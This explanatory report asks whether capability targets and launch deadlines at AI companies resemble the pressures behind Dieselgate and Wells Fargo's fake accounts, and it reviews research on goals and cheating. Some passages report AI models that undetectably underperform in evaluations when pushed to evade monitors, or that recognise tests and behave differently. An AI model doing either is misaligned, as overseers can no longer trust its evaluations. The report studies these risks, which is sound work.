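# Do Capability Targets and Launch Deadlines at AI Companies Create the Kind of Pressure That Led to Dieselgate?

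## What is being compared, and what would the comparison have to show?

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Their managers set capability targets, which are goals for what a model should be able to do, often with a date or test score attached. They also set launch dates for models and products. Before release, the companies test their models for dangerous abilities, which takes time and can reveal reasons to delay. At the carmaker Volkswagen and the American bank Wells Fargo, employees who could not meet management's goals honestly met them by cheating. Do researchers and safety testers at AI companies work under the same kind of pressure, and if so, how does it affect their work?

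### The two scandals

Dieselgate is the popular name for Volkswagen's cheating on American emissions tests, which became public in September 2015. Volkswagen considered selling diesel cars in the United States an important goal. Around 2006, supervisors in its engine department realised they could not design a diesel that would both meet the new American limit on nitrogen oxides and attract enough buyers. Volkswagen admitted in the Justice Department's *Rule 11 Plea Agreement* that engineers working under them wrote software that recognised the driving pattern of the official laboratory test, ran the pollution controls properly during the test and cut them back on the road. American regulators call this a defeat device, meaning a part or program that weakens pollution controls in normal driving without an accepted reason, such as protecting the engine from damage. Employees still certified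 the cars as compliant. When road tests in 2014 showed emissions of up to about 40 times the limit, they gave regulators false explanations for more than a year. The scheme covered about 590,000 cars in the United States and cost Volkswagen $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties there, according to the Justice Department's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*.

Wells Fargo's scandal grew out of cross-selling, which means selling more products to existing customers. The bank reported the number of products per household to investors as proof of its success, and the leaders of its branch business raised the sales plans nearly every year through 2013. By about 2010, people in various parts of that business thought the plans were far too high to meet by selling products that customers wanted or would use. Managers responded by pressing their subordinates harder. Employees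 forged signatures, opened accounts without customers' consent and moved customers' money into the new accounts so that they would count as sales. The bank accepted these facts in the Justice Department's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement*. Between 2011 and 2016, Wells Fargo dismissed more than 5,300 employees for breaches of sales ethics. It later paid $3 billion to settle the criminal and civil investigations, according to the Justice Department's *Wells Fargo Agrees to Pay $3 Billion*.

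### One model's path to release

GPT-6 Astra can serve as the example because OpenAI described the last weeks before the model's release in posts from August and September 2026.

In training, the first stage, computers adjust the model's internal numbers, first using huge amounts of text and then through reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and a grading system rewards good attempts. A capability target has its most direct effect during training, where it guides which tasks are included, how long a run continues and which result counts as success. Researchers can express the target as a score on a benchmark, a standard set of tasks for comparing models.

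A safety evaluation tests, before release, whether a model can do dangerous things or behaves in unwanted ways. Astra's evaluations had consequences while the model was still in development. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that, based on results from the previous few days and experts' views, it could not rule out that Astra had reached the level of hacking ability it calls Critical.

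Testing went on for several more weeks, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes some of it. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a benchmark for writing working attacks on known software flaws. Because those flaws might have been in Astra's training data, the staff built a second test from 20 severe flaws that had become public more recently. Experts also had Astra attack a well-protected web browser and operating system, where it found unknown flaws and wrote working attacks on them. Running an existing benchmark probably takes testers little work. The new test and the expert work take more, so a team short of time would be tempted to drop them first.

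How a company responds to such results depends on its safety framework, its published rules on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it must do when a model has them. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous capability that require stronger safeguards. A model reaches the Critical threshold in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack given only a general goal. In August OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that fell short of its stricter security rules. On 1 September it announced that it had placed the model at Critical and judged the safeguards good enough for release.

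OpenAI could not make that second judgement from a measurement alone. Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in a set of attempts to trick it into helping with cyber abuse, against 59% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In deciding whether 91.5% was enough, OpenAI also considered its monitoring systems and the limits it placed on who could use Astra's most advanced hacking skills. A developer can write out such reasoning as a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Outside evaluators, the government institutes and independent organisations that test a developer's models, can supply some of the evidence, and OpenAI said in August that it would work with some of them. But a carmaker needs a certificate from the US Environmental Protection Agency before it may sell a car, whereas OpenAI applied its own framework and drew its own conclusion.

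Astra came out on 3 September with its system card, the document in which a developer reports a model's safety evaluations at release. OpenAI had announced the card's main conclusions two days earlier and kept the detailed results for launch. Some of the findings were unwelcome. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that when testers pushed Astra to evade the company's monitors, it could deliberately underperform in an evaluation without being detected.

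Schedule pressure is pressure to finish or shorten work, including checks, to meet a fixed date such as a launch. It can affect every step after training, such as how many evaluations staff run, how they interpret a borderline result, how long they spend on safeguards and how carefully they write the system card. OpenAI released Astra 27 days after first warning about it, but that interval alone doesn't show whether the testers had the time they wanted.

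Staff who meet a capability target may also give the company a reason to delay the launch. Developers want models that program well, but skill at programming is closely related to skill at hacking, and on 7 August OpenAI reported advances in both at once. Staff would therefore have a motive to hope for a high score on the programming benchmark and a low one on the danger test. Volkswagen's engineers were in a simpler position because they only needed the car to look clean.

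### Three uses of Volkswagen's name

Some writers compare the car with the AI model. Ferrara (2026), in *Defeat Devices in AI Systems*, applies the legal term "defeat device" to any model that meets three conditions: its input differs in some way between the test and ordinary use, its behaviour changes with that difference without anyone declaring the change, and it does better by the test's own standard during the test than in use. Ferrara's definition covers both mechanisms that people installed and ones that emerged in training, and he argues that some have emerged in current frontier models. Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025), in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, draw the same parallel with Volkswagen, but add that in past cases where AI made a test uninformative, the impulse to deceive most often came from humans.

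The comparison has also been applied to benchmark scores. In April 2025 an experimental version of Meta's model Llama 4 Maverick briefly came second on LMArena, a public leaderboard that ranks models in head-to-head comparisons. Meta had entered that version but released a different one to the public. LMArena said in a statement that Gizmodo printed that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the entry to appeal to human voters. Beebom's *Meta Under Fire for Manipulating Llama 4 Benchmark* reported that some critics also accused Meta of training Llama 4 on benchmark test questions, which the head of its generative AI division denied. Ferrara counts the leaderboard entry as a defeat device. People did make choices in this case, but the score measured how much users liked the answers, not how dangerous the model was.

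The question is whether capability targets and launch dates press researchers and testers at AI companies into cutting corners on safety. This question about staff is easily confused with claims about models. *The Machine That Knew When It Was Watched*, a Substack essay by kellenbetts, describes Dieselgate as a case of deceptive alignment, in which a system behaves well only while it believes it is being evaluated. The essay applies the term to both Volkswagen's software and its corporate culture. One of its main examples from AI is Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that showed internal signs of recognising a test in 7.6% of the exchanges in its behavioural tests, often without mentioning it.

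That finding is about a model's behaviour. If anything, it is evidence against similar misconduct by staff, because Anthropic's own researchers looked for the behaviour and the company published what they found before releasing the model, a contrast with Volkswagen that kellenbetts also draws. Conversely, hurried testers might skip half their work on a model that behaves the same whether or not anyone is testing it.

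### How much does the claim about staff assert?

The mildest version of the claim is that staff feel pressure because they have targets and deadlines and know that missing them has consequences. Employee testimony or internal planning documents could establish this.

A stronger version of the claim is that the pressure degrades safety checks. Showing this would require evidence that staff skipped, shortened or did a check badly, and some reason to think they would have done it properly with more time. Complaints about a frantic month would not be enough.

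The strongest claim is that pressure leads people to deceive regulators or the public. The conspiracy charge against Volkswagen shows what this requires. For the part of the charge concerning false statements under the Clean Air Act, the Justice Department listed a statement or omission that was false, material, and made knowingly by the company. A rushed tester who overlooks a danger and reports that there is none has made a false statement without intending to deceive anyone.

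Evidence of pressure does not show that checks got worse, because people can respond to pressure in other ways. According to the Justice Department, Wells Fargo regularly lowered its sales goals mid-year from 2012, and employees still largely missed them. Thousands cheated, but many others seem to have just fallen short. An AI developer can likewise postpone a launch, add testers or release a model with some of its abilities restricted. Deadlines are also so common in business that their presence at a company is weak evidence that its staff cut corners.

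Worse checks also do not by themselves show deception. At Wells Fargo, prosecutors distinguished forged and unauthorised accounts from accounts that employees talked customers into, which the customers agreed to but did not need. They called the second practice unethical but kept it apart from the fraud. Similarly, an AI developer might run fewer evaluations than it should but report this openly in the system card, in which case readers could think the company reckless but would not have been deceived.

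A company can deceive without weakening the test. Volkswagen's cars went through the official laboratory test as the rules prescribed, and the company cheated through software in the cars. An AI developer could in principle test a model thoroughly and then leave the worst results out of the system card. An investigator who looked only for shortened tests would miss that deception.

The evidence from both scandals also has selection bias. People study Volkswagen and Wells Fargo because employees there cheated, and they rarely study companies that set equally hard goals and had no scandal. The two cases therefore show that pressure can lead to fraud, but not how often it does. Even within Volkswagen, people responded differently to the same pressure. Some engineers objected to the software in 2006, and a supervisor told them to go ahead and not get caught. In August 2015, one employee disobeyed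 instructions and told Californian regulators that the cars treated their emissions differently in the laboratory and on the road.

Proving the strongest claim about an AI developer would take something like an internal message showing that staff knew a published safety result was false or misleading and let it stand to meet a deadline or target. The lack of such a message in public would be only weak evidence against the claim, because misconduct can stay hidden for years. Almost nine years passed between the Volkswagen supervisor's decision and the regulators' public notice of violation, and for most of that time an outsider would have seen ambitious sales plans and good test results.

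## How did targets turn into cheating at Volkswagen and Wells Fargo?

Court papers now reveal much of what outsiders could not see at Volkswagen. The main source is the statement of facts in the Department of Justice's plea agreement of January 2017, which Volkswagen accepted as true. It identifies six supervisors by letter rather than by name, all senior staff ranked below the management board. It therefore covers what department heads told their engineers, but not what they had heard from the board.

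### A diesel that had to pass the test and sell

Stricter American limits on nitrogen oxides applied in full from the 2007 model year. Around 2006, Volkswagen's engineers were designing a new 2.0-litre diesel engine for American passenger cars in a project called US'07. The plea agreement gives no figure for Volkswagen's sales goal. It describes the conflict between that goal and the limits in terms of what customers would accept, not what the parts would cost.

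The conflict is easier to see in a larger 3.0-litre engine that Volkswagen's subsidiary Audi developed in the same years. Audi's cars cleaned their exhaust by injecting AdBlue, a solution of urea and water. Injecting enough of it all the time would have required more frequent servicing and a bigger tank, which would have taken up boot space. Audi's engineers programmed the cars to clean the exhaust properly during the official test and to save AdBlue on the road. They could apparently have built a car with a smaller boot that cleaned its exhaust properly on the road too, but they thought it would be harder to sell.

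The launch date was probably less rigid than the emissions limit. The project was named for 2007, but the first cars with the new 2.0-litre engine were 2009 models. Volkswagen still faced a deadline every year, because it had to apply for new certificates for each model year. Once staff had certified a car falsely, they had to repeat the false statement each year or the company had to stop selling the car.

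### Who approved the software

Volkswagen's engineers borrowed the idea from Audi. On 17 May 2006, one of them described Audi's software in an email to colleagues and warned them not to use it in its current form. The engineer called it pure cycle-beating, where the cycle is the fixed driving pattern used in the official test. That autumn, lower-level engineers, backed by their supervisors, took their objections to the head of the engine department but were overruled.

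The project ran into technical problems in 2007, and the arguments started again under a new department head. At a contentious meeting on 5 October, the new head let the work go ahead, although he knew that only the software would get the cars through the American tests. The following month he emailed colleagues photographs of himself with the governor of California at an event where he had promoted the cars as "green diesel".

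The software relied on the test being predictable. American regulators measured emissions on a dynamometer, a set of rollers on which a car runs in place, while the driver followed a published pattern of speeds. In the software's mode for ordinary driving, the cars sometimes emitted 35 times as much nitrogen oxide as American standards allowed.

In 2012 parts began to fail in customers' cars. The engineers suspected that these cars were staying in test mode on the road, which put more stress on the exhaust system than it could take for long. In July they explained this to two supervisors, one in engine development and one in quality management. Each supervisor told them to destroy the document they had used to show how the software worked.

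The engineers then reprogrammed the cars to start in road mode and switch to test mode only when they detected a test. To make detection more reliable, they added a check on the steering wheel, which stays still when a car is on rollers. Some employees again raised concerns and asked their superiors for a decision, and a supervisor approved the new function in April 2013. Volkswagen put it into new cars and later into customers' existing cars through software updates. Employees told regulators and customers that the update from around 2014 was meant to improve the cars.

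By this time the pressure on the engineers had changed. Years after the first launch, they were trying to stop cars that Volkswagen had already sold from breaking down. An honest repair would have meant admitting that every earlier certificate was false. The sales goal explains why supervisors adopted the software in 2006 better than why staff refined it in 2013.

### How a road test exposed it

Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by measuring emissions on the road, in a study commissioned by the International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit research organisation. Two of the three vehicles they drove were Volkswagens with the 2.0-litre engine, and these produced the readings of up to about 40 times the limit. The same models passed on the dynamometer. An ordinary drive has no published pattern for software to recognise, so the researchers didn't need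 to know about the software to get around it.

Volkswagen employees learned of the results in March 2014. Engineers formed a task force to handle the regulators' questions, and in April its members gave a supervisor an estimate of what it could cost the company if the software were discovered, including fines for each car. Supervisors decided to hide the software while appearing to cooperate. In October 2014, employees told California's air regulator that driving patterns and technical issues explained the readings.

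Regulators' one strong source of leverage was their power to refuse approval for the next year's models. In January 2015 the Californian regulator refused to approve Audi's 2016 models with the 3.0-litre engine until Audi confirmed that they did not have the same problem. To get approval, Audi employees falsely confirmed this in March, and the regulator approved the cars a day later. Regulators then threatened to withhold certificates for Volkswagen's 2016 models. In August supervisors approved a script for a meeting in California that was meant to keep the software secret and win approval for the new cars, but one employee departed from it. The threat to the launch helped lead Volkswagen to admit to the defeat device on 3 September.

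### The carbon-dioxide affair

The account of Dieselgate in which a chief executive's target led directly to fraud comes from a separate episode, and the evidence for it is much weaker.

In early November 2015 Volkswagen announced that it had understated the fuel consumption and carbon-dioxide emissions of about 800,000 cars sold in Europe. Days later *Bild am Sonntag* reported that several engineers had confessed to manipulating the figures. They blamed the ambitious goals of Martin Winterkorn, the chief executive who had resigned in September, according to Daily Sabah's *VW engineers admit manipulating CO2 emissions data* (2015). Winterkorn had said at the Geneva motor show in March 2012 that Volkswagen wanted to cut its carbon-dioxide emissions by 30% by 2015. The engineers did not dare tell him how difficult this would be, according to *Bild*'s report, cited by Fortune (2015). DW reported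 that they allegedly cheated by raising tyre pressure to more than 3.5 bar and mixing diesel into the engine oil, both of which made the cars use less fuel.

*Bild* attributed its report only to information it said it had received. A Volkswagen spokesman confirmed that employees had pointed to irregularities in how the company determined fuel consumption, but declined to comment on the rest. Insurance Journal (2015), citing a person familiar with the matter, reported that Volkswagen had also offered an amnesty, promising not to fire or sue ordinary staff who cooperated, while still holding senior managers to account. The amnesty made it safer for staff to confess, but it also made a chief executive who had already left a convenient person to blame.

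On 9 December Volkswagen retracted most of its earlier account. Auto Remarketing's *VW's European CO2 issues addressed* reported that the company had cut its estimate of affected cars to about 36,000, in nine model variants, less than a twentieth of the first figure. In those variants the error averaged a few grams of carbon dioxide, or 0.1 to 0.2 litres of fuel per 100 kilometres, according to Automotive Powertrain Technology International (2015). Volkswagen also dropped its forecast that the affair would cost it €2 billion in earnings, Fortune reported. In a statement that appears in IndustryWeek's *VW Catches a Break, However Small*, the company said it had not confirmed the suspicion of unlawful changes to the fuel figures of its current production cars.

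Volkswagen reached this verdict on itself three months after admitting that it had cheated American regulators. DW's *German government 'hiding CO2 emissions test results'* (2016) gives a further reason for caution. It describes documents leaked to the magazine *Stern*, according to which Volkswagen and the German Transport Ministry worked together in 2015 to defuse the affair. The evidence for the confession is one newspaper's unnamed source, and the exoneration comes from the company's own inquiry, so Winterkorn's 30% goal is not a proven cause of fraud. The fraud that Volkswagen did admit in court involved a legal limit and a sales ambition, and the plea agreement mentions no numerical target from the chief executive.

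### Daily quotas at Wells Fargo

Numerical targets are much easier to find at Wells Fargo. The most detailed account is Wells Fargo's *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017), which the bank's independent directors published after their law firm had conducted 100 interviews and searched more than 35 million documents. Bloxham (2017) objected in *Here's How Wells Fargo's Board Of Directors Just Failed Customers* that the directors had largely ignored the board's central role in the scandal. The directors did concede that they should have centralised risk management earlier, demanded more detailed plans from management and pushed harder for a change of leadership. Bloxham's objection mainly concerns who was to blame at the top, and the directors' account of what happened in the branches agrees with the facts the bank admitted to prosecutors three years later.

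The pressure at Wells Fargo began with the cross-sell metric, the ratio of products to households that the bank reported to investors. According to the Justice Department, growth in this ratio affected the pay of some executives, including the head of the branch business. In October 2012, that division's risk officer asked in an email why the head was making a plan "that we know isn't attainable". A colleague replied that she was "backed up against the wall due to the cross-sell metric". People inside the bank called such plans 50/50 plans, because the leadership expected only half the regions to meet them.

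Wells Fargo's leadership passed sales goals down to regions and then to branches, and managers ranked people at each level against one another. A daily and monthly report called the Motivator listed sales rankings down to the district. Employees could check their own progress on scorecards that were updated daily. Every January, a campaign called Jump into January raised the daily targets, and bankers listed friends and relatives to sell to. Some held back accounts in December to count them in January. Under one regional president in Los Angeles, district managers put on costumes and formed two lines, and each manager had to run between them to a whiteboard and report a sales figure. In Arizona, managers held calls several times a day to discuss results.

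Many Wells Fargo employees believed they would lose their jobs if they missed their goals. Witnesses told the lawyers that managers did sometimes transfer or dismiss people for this, but the lawyers could not establish how often. Staff turnover reached 41% in the year to October 2012, but this is weak evidence of fear because turnover was also high at other financial companies. In 2010, teller turnover was 33% at Wells Fargo and 28% at other financial companies, according to the bank's own comparison.

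Wells Fargo's directors found that the bank was firing about 1% of its branch workforce each year for breaches of sales ethics. When the chief executive saw that figure in 2013, he took it as proof that nearly everyone behaved well. But the 1% included only people the bank had caught, and firing them left the same goals in place for their replacements.

Cheating also made the next year's goals harder to meet. The Justice Department found that when Wells Fargo's leaders set new sales goals, they aimed to exceed the previous year's sales and rarely accounted for the fraudulent ones. A branch that had met its target by opening fake accounts therefore had to open even more the next year, or make more honest sales than it ever had.

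Wells Fargo's quality checks led employees to fake more things. At one point an account had to receive $100 before a banker could get credit for selling it, so employees moved customers' money, or their own, into accounts nobody had asked for. The bank also rewarded bankers for opening online banking profiles, which needed an active debit card, so employees invented PINs for cards customers had not requested. Employees entered false phone numbers to keep the bank's survey staff from reaching unhappy customers, and one branch manager and her staff replaced at least 192 numbers this way. The regional head in Arizona treated the bank's minimum standard as a target. She told a district manager to keep branches above the required 87.5% of new accounts with money in them, and warned about the "opportunity costs" of getting all of them funded.

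Misconduct followed the goals fairly closely. Consultants working for the directors counted 288 allegations of sales misconduct in the second quarter of 2007 and 1,469 in the last quarter of 2013. Dismissals and resignations after investigations rose from 61 to 447 over the same period. Both figures then fell as the growth in goals slowed. The bank was also paying more attention to misconduct by then, so lower goals cannot explain the whole decline, and part of the earlier rise may reflect more reporting. Such changes do not as easily explain the share of new accounts that customers put money into, which dropped from about 90% in 2005 to below 80% in 2012 and passed 95% by 2016. Fake deposits would have made the drop look smaller than it was. A case history cannot isolate the effect of the goals, which is why psychologists have also studied goals and cheating in experiments.

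Estimates of the number of unauthorised accounts at Wells Fargo vary with the period and products covered. The bank's consultants flagged 1,534,280 deposit accounts, opened between May 2011 and July 2015, that customers might not have authorised. Los Angeles Times' *Wells Fargo sales practices report* put the total at up to 2.1 million. Both figures are upper estimates rather than counts of proven fraud. Prosecutors examined a wider range of products over a longer period, from 2002 to 2016, and the bank admitted to millions of unauthorised or fraudulent accounts and products. Between 2011 and 2016, the bank referred more than 23,000 employees for investigation. Almost all of those who lost their jobs or resigned worked in branches.

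### Did people cheat for money or out of habit?

Pressure is not the only possible explanation. Employees might have cheated because it paid, or because colleagues had shown them how.

Cheating at Wells Fargo could earn a banker a bonus, but a small one. In early 2012 a banker who made about 9 qualifying sales a day could earn $250 for the quarter. The bonus rose to $500 for 11 sales a day and $800 for 13. Going from 9 to 13 meant roughly 250 more sales in a quarter for an extra $550, or a little over $2 a sale, which seems a small reward for forging a signature. Promotion may have been the bigger reward, since managers often promoted the people who sold the most.

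The directors' lawyers reviewed 1,341 files on employees who had been dismissed or had resigned over sales misconduct, looking for motives. Most of the dismissed employees admitted the misconduct. They often blamed sales pressure and seldom mentioned bonuses. The directors acknowledged that this might be partly self-serving, since pressure from a boss is a more sympathetic excuse than wanting money. The files were also not a random sample, because the lawyers deliberately included a large share of managers. After 2010 the bank tied both bonuses and performance ratings to sales, so fear of a bad rating and desire for a bonus both gave employees a reason to cheat.

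Misconduct at Wells Fargo rose as sales goals rose and fell when they eased, which habit alone would not explain. But habit does explain a good deal about how the misconduct spread. Employees who changed branches took their methods with them. One East Coast branch manager had learned on the West Coast to tell customers that debit cards came with their accounts. Another branch manager had a teenage daughter with 24 accounts and a husband with 21, which suggests that some of the misconduct had become almost routine.

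Volkswagen's plea agreement mentions no bonuses for the engineers. Habit probably mattered there too, since Audi already had similar software in 2006 and Volkswagen put a defeat device into the next generation of the engine around 2011. The motive was clearer in the final months, when employees destroyed documents to protect the company and themselves from legal consequences.

### One decision against thousands

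At Volkswagen, a fairly small group of engineers and supervisors chose one technical method of cheating, and the company then built it into hundreds of thousands of cars. By January 2017, American prosecutors had indicted six executives and employees, according to the Justice Department. At Wells Fargo, thousands of people each committed small frauds that required no special skill, often one account at a time.

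Superiors also played different roles at the two companies. Volkswagen's engineers asked for permission and got it, so any of several supervisors could have stopped the scheme by refusing. Wells Fargo's leaders rarely had to order misconduct. Junior staff often accused their own branch managers of explicitly directing it, but employees accused a district manager, one level up, in only 9 of the 1,341 files. From 2002 the bank trained its staff in sales ethics while its leaders kept raising the goals, so an executive could sincerely disapprove of cheating and still cause more of it.

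Volkswagen's fraud was hard to detect, but measuring the cars' emissions on the road exposed it. At Wells Fargo, individual cases were easy to detect, but the scale of the problem was hard to see. An internal investigator counted 63 cases of sales manipulation in 2000 and projected 680 for 2004. The *Los Angeles Times* reported on the practices in 2013. Yet when the board's risk committee asked in 2015 for the total number of dismissals across the branch business, managers reported 230, which left out most of them. The directors learned of the roughly 5,300 dismissals only through the settlements of September 2016.

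An AI developer could in principle go wrong in either way. A few people might alter one important safety evaluation, which would affect every decision based on it. Or many testers under schedule pressure might each leave out something small, so that the model is released half-tested without anyone having decided that it should be.

### Five conditions that both cases share

The five conditions below are this report's own summary, based on a comparison of the two cases. Neither the prosecutors nor the bank's directors listed causes common to both, and the evidence is stronger for some conditions than for others.

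1. A fixed target with a date. Wells Fargo gave its bankers daily and quarterly sales goals. Volkswagen faced a legal limit that applied in full from the 2007 model year, and a new round of certification every year after that. Its sales goal was vaguer, and the first cars came later than the project's name suggests.

2. No honest way to meet the target in time. Wells Fargo's own leaders expected half the regions to miss their plans. Volkswagen's supervisors thought they could build a clean diesel or one that would sell, but not both.

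3. A personal cost for saying so. Bank employees feared for their ratings and jobs, and even senior leaders in the branch business were often afraid to disagree with its head. The evidence from Volkswagen is thinner. Superiors overruled the engineers who objected, but the plea agreement does not record that they punished them, and the story of engineers too frightened to speak to Winterkorn comes from *Bild*.

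4. A check that people can pass without serving its purpose. Volkswagen's cars met the limit on the rollers and broke it on the road. At Wells Fargo a $100 deposit was supposed to show that a customer wanted an account, and employees could make the deposit themselves.

5. Little chance of early detection from outside. American regulators tested for nitrogen oxides in the laboratory, where the software worked, and more than seven years passed between the decision to use it and the road study. A Wells Fargo customer might notice one strange account but had no way of knowing about the others. The bank's main federal regulator could ask for the wider picture, but in 2015 it received information that understated both the sales pressure and the scale of the misconduct.

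## What does research show about goals, deadlines and corner-cutting?

Experimenters isolate the effect of a goal by giving some people a target, asking others only to do their best, and counting how many in each group misreport their results. Researchers cannot isolate that effect in the two scandals.

### Lying about a word game

*Goal Setting as a Motivator of Unethical Behavior* (Schweitzer, Ordóñez and Douma, 2004) reports an experiment with 154 undergraduates. In each of seven rounds, the students had one minute to make words from seven letters. The researchers told some students to do their best, gave others a goal of nine words a round, and gave a third group the same goal plus $2 each time they met it. The goal was hard, set at the 90th percentile of results in a pilot study, and even the students offered money met it in only about a quarter of rounds.

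Afterwards the students checked their own words with a dictionary and ticked a box for each round to show whether they had made nine valid ones. The experimenters left the room. Students put their workbooks and answer sheets into separate sealed boxes, and those in the paid group took their earnings from an envelope of cash, so a false claim seemed impossible to trace. But the researchers had given each student a unique set of letters in a final round, which let them match each workbook to its answer sheet without learning anyone's name.

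| Instruction | Students | Overstated at least one round | Claimed nine words after making eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do your best | 57 | 10.5% | 4 of 27 cases (15%) |
| Nine words, no reward | 44 | 22.7% | 10 of 29 cases (34%) |
| Nine words, $2 a round | 53 | 30.2% | 16 of 33 cases (48%) |

Students with a goal overstated their results significantly more often than they understated them, while students without a goal made both errors about equally often. Some of the overstatements may have been miscounts, but carelessness should also lead students to understate their results.

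The effect of a goal with no money attached is less certain than the table suggests. Schweitzer and colleagues used one-sided tests, which look for a difference only in the predicted direction. For the share of students who overstated, the difference between the unpaid goal and no goal just met the usual 5% standard (p = 0.048) and would not have met it in a two-sided test. The difference between the paid and unpaid goals could easily have been due to chance. The goals did not clearly make the students more productive, although the researchers thought the one-minute limit might have hidden a benefit.

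The near-miss result is the most likely to apply to AI companies. Students with a goal who were honest in some rounds and dishonest in others averaged 7.5 valid words in the rounds they lied about and 5.0 in the rounds they reported honestly. A small lie is easier to justify to oneself. A researcher whose model falls one point short of a benchmark target can find a faulty question to exclude or a reason to run the test again, and may even be right to do so, but neither would close a 20-point gap. A tester whose model scores barely above a capability threshold faces the same temptation.

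The experiment's secrecy applies less well to AI companies. Schweitzer and colleagues warned that goals might not increase cheating significantly where other people can see the results and hold someone responsible for them. Colleagues at an AI company may be able to rerun a benchmark, and outsiders can do so after release. A safety evaluation that only a few employees ever see is closer to the experiment's sealed box. A false claim at an AI company could also bring far more than the experiment's $2, but it could end a career, so the experiment does not show whether higher stakes would make people more or less honest.

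### Are goals dangerous in general?

In *Goals Gone Wild* (2009), two of those researchers, Ordóñez and Schweitzer, and two colleagues used the result to criticize management by targets more broadly. *Goals Gone Wild* compares goals to a prescription drug, which can be effective but needs careful dosing and supervision. One of its examples is the Ford Pinto, a small car that Ford wanted to sell in 1970, weighing under 2,000 pounds and priced under $2,000. According to the paper, several levels of management signed off on safety checks that nobody had performed, including one on a fuel tank that could catch fire in a collision.

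Locke and Latham, who had helped build the research on goal setting, objected strongly in *Has goal setting gone wild, or have its attackers abandoned good scholarship?* (2009). That research includes hundreds of experiments in which specific, difficult goals improved performance. They accused their critics of relying on anecdotes and asked whether the cheating in the word game was a typical finding.

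The critics conceded that it was not. In *On Good Scholarship, Goal Setting, and Scholars Gone Wild* (2009), they replied that experimenters usually design tasks that give participants no opportunity to cheat, and so cannot observe cheating. This is a good explanation of why evidence was missing, but it does not supply any. They also accepted that laboratory experiments are a poor way to measure how strong an effect would be in a real organisation. Their anecdotes have the same weakness as the Volkswagen and Wells Fargo cases, because people tell the story of the Pinto but not the stories of cars that met tight targets safely.

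Locke and Latham's goal-setting theory may be less reassuring for AI companies than it first appears. In a 2006 review, they wrote that harder goals produce better performance as long as people are committed to the goal, are able to reach it and have no conflicting goals. A tester who must be thorough and also meet a tight deadline has conflicting goals. Managers who set a capability target for a model that hasn't been built yet often cannot know whether their staff are able to reach it.

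*Goals Gone Wild* also describes experiments in which goals made people's work worse without leading them to lie. Staw and Boettger (1990) asked students to proofread a paragraph that contained both grammatical errors and obvious content errors. Students told to do their best were more likely to correct both kinds than students told to correct one kind. Gilliland and Landis (1992) gave participants difficult goals for both quantity and quality in a stock-picking task, and the participants sacrificed quality.

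These two results matter more for safety testers than the word game does. A manager can count the evaluations a team completes, but it is harder to measure how carefully someone read the model's answers. A team that must finish ten evaluations by a certain day might finish all ten, report them accurately and never look into a strange answer that none of them covered. Testers have one protection the proofreading students lacked, because looking for strange answers is part of their job.

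### What later studies add

In more recent experiments, Chao and Larkin (2017) separated goals from two things that usually accompany them, pay and comparison with other people. Their working paper, *Goal-Based Systems and Cheating*, last revised in June 2026, reports that goals alone produced minimal cheating. This fits the weak result for the unpaid goal in the word game. These results suggest that an investigator should ask what an AI company attaches to its capability targets, such as bonuses, rankings or promotions, as well as whether it has them.

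Research on students is similarly mixed, though it concerns a different kind of goal. Psychologists call the wish to demonstrate competence, as opposed to the wish to learn, a "performance goal". In *The Effect of Performance Goals and Evaluation Standard on Cheating*, Fritz, González Cruz and colleagues (2026) encouraged some university students to try to look competent in what the students thought was an aptitude test. The researchers registered their predictions in advance and ran the experiment twice, in a laboratory with 238 students and online with 253. The effects were inconsistent and depended on the setting and the type of cheating. An earlier meta-analysis, *Elucidating the associations between achievement goals and academic dishonesty*, pooled 33 studies with 19,787 participants. It found signs of a link between performance goals and cheating when researchers observed behaviour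 or asked about intentions, but not when students reported their own past cheating.

The desire to look competent could plausibly motivate researchers at a company whose models compete on public leaderboards, but these studies give no reason to expect it to lead reliably to cheating. It also differs from having to meet a numerical target by a deadline.

The broadest summary of this research supports the critics of goals. *What Causes Unethical Behavior?* (Belle and Cantarelli, 2017) combined 137 experiments from 73 articles and concluded that challenging performance goals, time pressure and seeing members of one's own group misbehave all increase unethical behaviour, while monitoring reduces it.

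A meta-analysis is only as reliable as the experiments in it, however, and some findings in this field have failed to replicate. Belle and Cantarelli also concluded that moral reminders reduce unethical conduct. A year later, 19 laboratories with 4,674 participants repeated a well-known study of one such reminder, in which people cheated less after listing the Ten Commandments. Medical Xpress' *No evidence that moral reminders reduce cheating behavior, replication effort concludes* (2018) reported that the laboratories could not reproduce the result. That failure does not refute the findings on goals, but it is a reason to trust the direction of an effect in this literature more than its size.

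AI companies release models in quick succession, so the effect of consecutive hard goals is also relevant. Welsh and Ordóñez tested this in 2014 with 159 undergraduates who did a series of tasks for money. Some had high goals throughout, while others had low, rising or falling goals or were told to do their best. High goals produced more cheaters, according to Quartz's *Setting too many stretch goals can backfire on managers*. W. P. Carey School of Business' *Do aggressive goals drive unethical behavior?* (2016) attributes the result to exhaustion, since people pursuing a difficult goal often feel drained and find it harder to control themselves. That explanation is less certain than the result itself, because Belle and Cantarelli found mixed evidence on whether depleted self-control leads to misconduct.

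Fear may be a stronger motive at work than in a laboratory, where students playing a word game don't have jobs at stake. Marie Mitchell, a management researcher, argues in the University of Georgia's *Study: High-pressure expectations lead to unethical behavior* that employees cheat mainly to protect themselves, especially if they think their jobs are at risk.

The wording of a goal also seems to matter. Welsh, Bush and colleagues (2019), in *Reconceptualizing goal setting's dark side*, compared outcome goals, which specify a result, with learning goals, which ask people to work out how to do something. In laboratory and field studies, learning goals reduced unethical behaviour without reducing performance, and difficult outcome goals did the most harm. A manager who asks a tester to "clear this model for release on the 14th" is setting an outcome goal, and is also revealing which answer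 they want. Asking the tester to "find out what this model can do" would set a learning goal.

### How a deadline weakens a check without a lie

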